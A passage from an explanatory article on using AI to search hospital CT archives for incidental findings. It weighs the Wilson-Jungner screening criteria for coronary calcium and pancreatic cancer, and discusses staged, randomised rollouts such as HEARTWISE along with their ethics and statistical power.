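The best argument for the proposal is that it could make a difficult trial possible. Davenport wants trials in which some patients' incidental findings are left alone. Kwee and colleagues doubt that enough people would volunteer once they knew they had a possible tumour. In their alternative, patients would agree in advance to have the radiologist see either the full scan or the masked one, chosen at random. Researchers would compare how long and how well the two groups lived. The trial would need many patients and years of follow-up, but it would directly measure the net effect of incidental findings.

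A hospital can adopt a milder version now by not searching for findings that rarely matter. Many radiologists in Groningen already do not report thyroid nodules they see on CT scans taken for other reasons.

### Would an archive search pass the screening criteria?

Screening means testing people without symptoms who haven't asked for the test, according to *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases*. An AI search of old scans fits that description for any disease the original doctor didn't suspect. In 1968 the World Health Organization published James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner's ten criteria for screening, and *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* still uses them as its framework for testing newborns.

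Kwee and colleagues applied the criteria to the search for incidental findings in general. They judged that it fails four and that it is unclear whether it meets the other six. A search for one finding can do better or worse. The table applies the criteria to two possible archive searches, using the evidence from the calcium trials and from Ningbo.

| Criterion | Coronary calcium score of 100 or more | Pancreatic cancer on scans over a year old |
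|---|---|---|
| Important health problem | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted treatment | Yes, statins | Surgery, if the cancer is still early |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | Usually | In specialist centres |
| Recognisable early stage | Yes, for years | Yes, but usually under a year |
| Suitable test | Yes, if a radiologist confirms it | Unproven on old scans |
| Test acceptable to the population | Unknown for old scans | Unknown for old scans |
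| Natural course understood | Largely | Partly |
| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Within each country | For cancer, less so for cysts |
| Cost balanced against other care | Unknown | Unknown |
| Continuing process, not a single project | Only if new scans are included | Only if new scans are included |

Calcium meets most of the criteria. The pancreatic search fails mainly on timing, since it would come too late for most dangerous cancers.

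The last criterion is hard for any archive search to meet. A hospital that clears its backlog once and then stops reporting calcium will have a new backlog within a year. If it first starts reporting calcium on every new chest CT, the archive search only has to cover older scans, and later patients don't have to wait for a reread.

### For and against a staged, randomised start

Kwee and colleagues quote Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland, who argued in 1971 that a doctor who initiates screening should have "conclusive evidence" that it can change the course of the disease. By that standard, no hospital could yet start searching its archive as routine care. But a hospital has a stronger reason to act than an ordinary screening programme does, because the disease may be visible on a scan the hospital took, so starting with a trial is a reasonable compromise.

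The hospital could search for one finding in a randomly chosen part of the archive, measure what follows, and then decide whether to continue. HEARTWISE plans something similar for calcium, with immediate notification in one group and a six-month delay in the other. Apart from chance, any difference in tests and treatment between the groups during those six months would be due to the notification. The hospital's staff would also be able to check their estimate of how many patients come in before searching the whole archive.

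The main objection is the delay, because in HEARTWISE the AI will already have found calcium in the people who have to wait to be told. Waiting is easier to defend for calcium, since a statin works over years, than for a large aneurysm or a possible cancer. For those, the hospital could randomise the order in which the AI reads the scans and tell every patient promptly once a radiologist has confirmed a finding, so that it wouldn't be holding back known results.

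Some people in the later group might die of a disease that an earlier search would have found, but a hospital that can check only 400 flags at a time has to make some patients wait. Starting with the patients at highest risk would probably help more people in the first months but leave no fair comparison group. Randomising the order among patients of similar age and risk would keep the comparison fair, and the hospital could still begin with the higher-risk groups.

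A single hospital can't expect to learn whether the search saves lives. If it randomly chose half of the 100,000 scans to search first, it would contact about 42 people with the disease. Even if treatment cut their risk of dying over five years from 20% to 10%, that would prevent only about four deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. To find out whether the search saves lives, dozens of hospitals would have to use the same design and combine their results. But one hospital could measure needless tests, complications and waiting times within a year.

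A hospital with enough staff to check the whole archive within a few weeks can't justify a delay by the need to ration staff time. Making patients wait would then serve only the research, and the hospital would need an ethics committee's approval and possibly the patients' consent.
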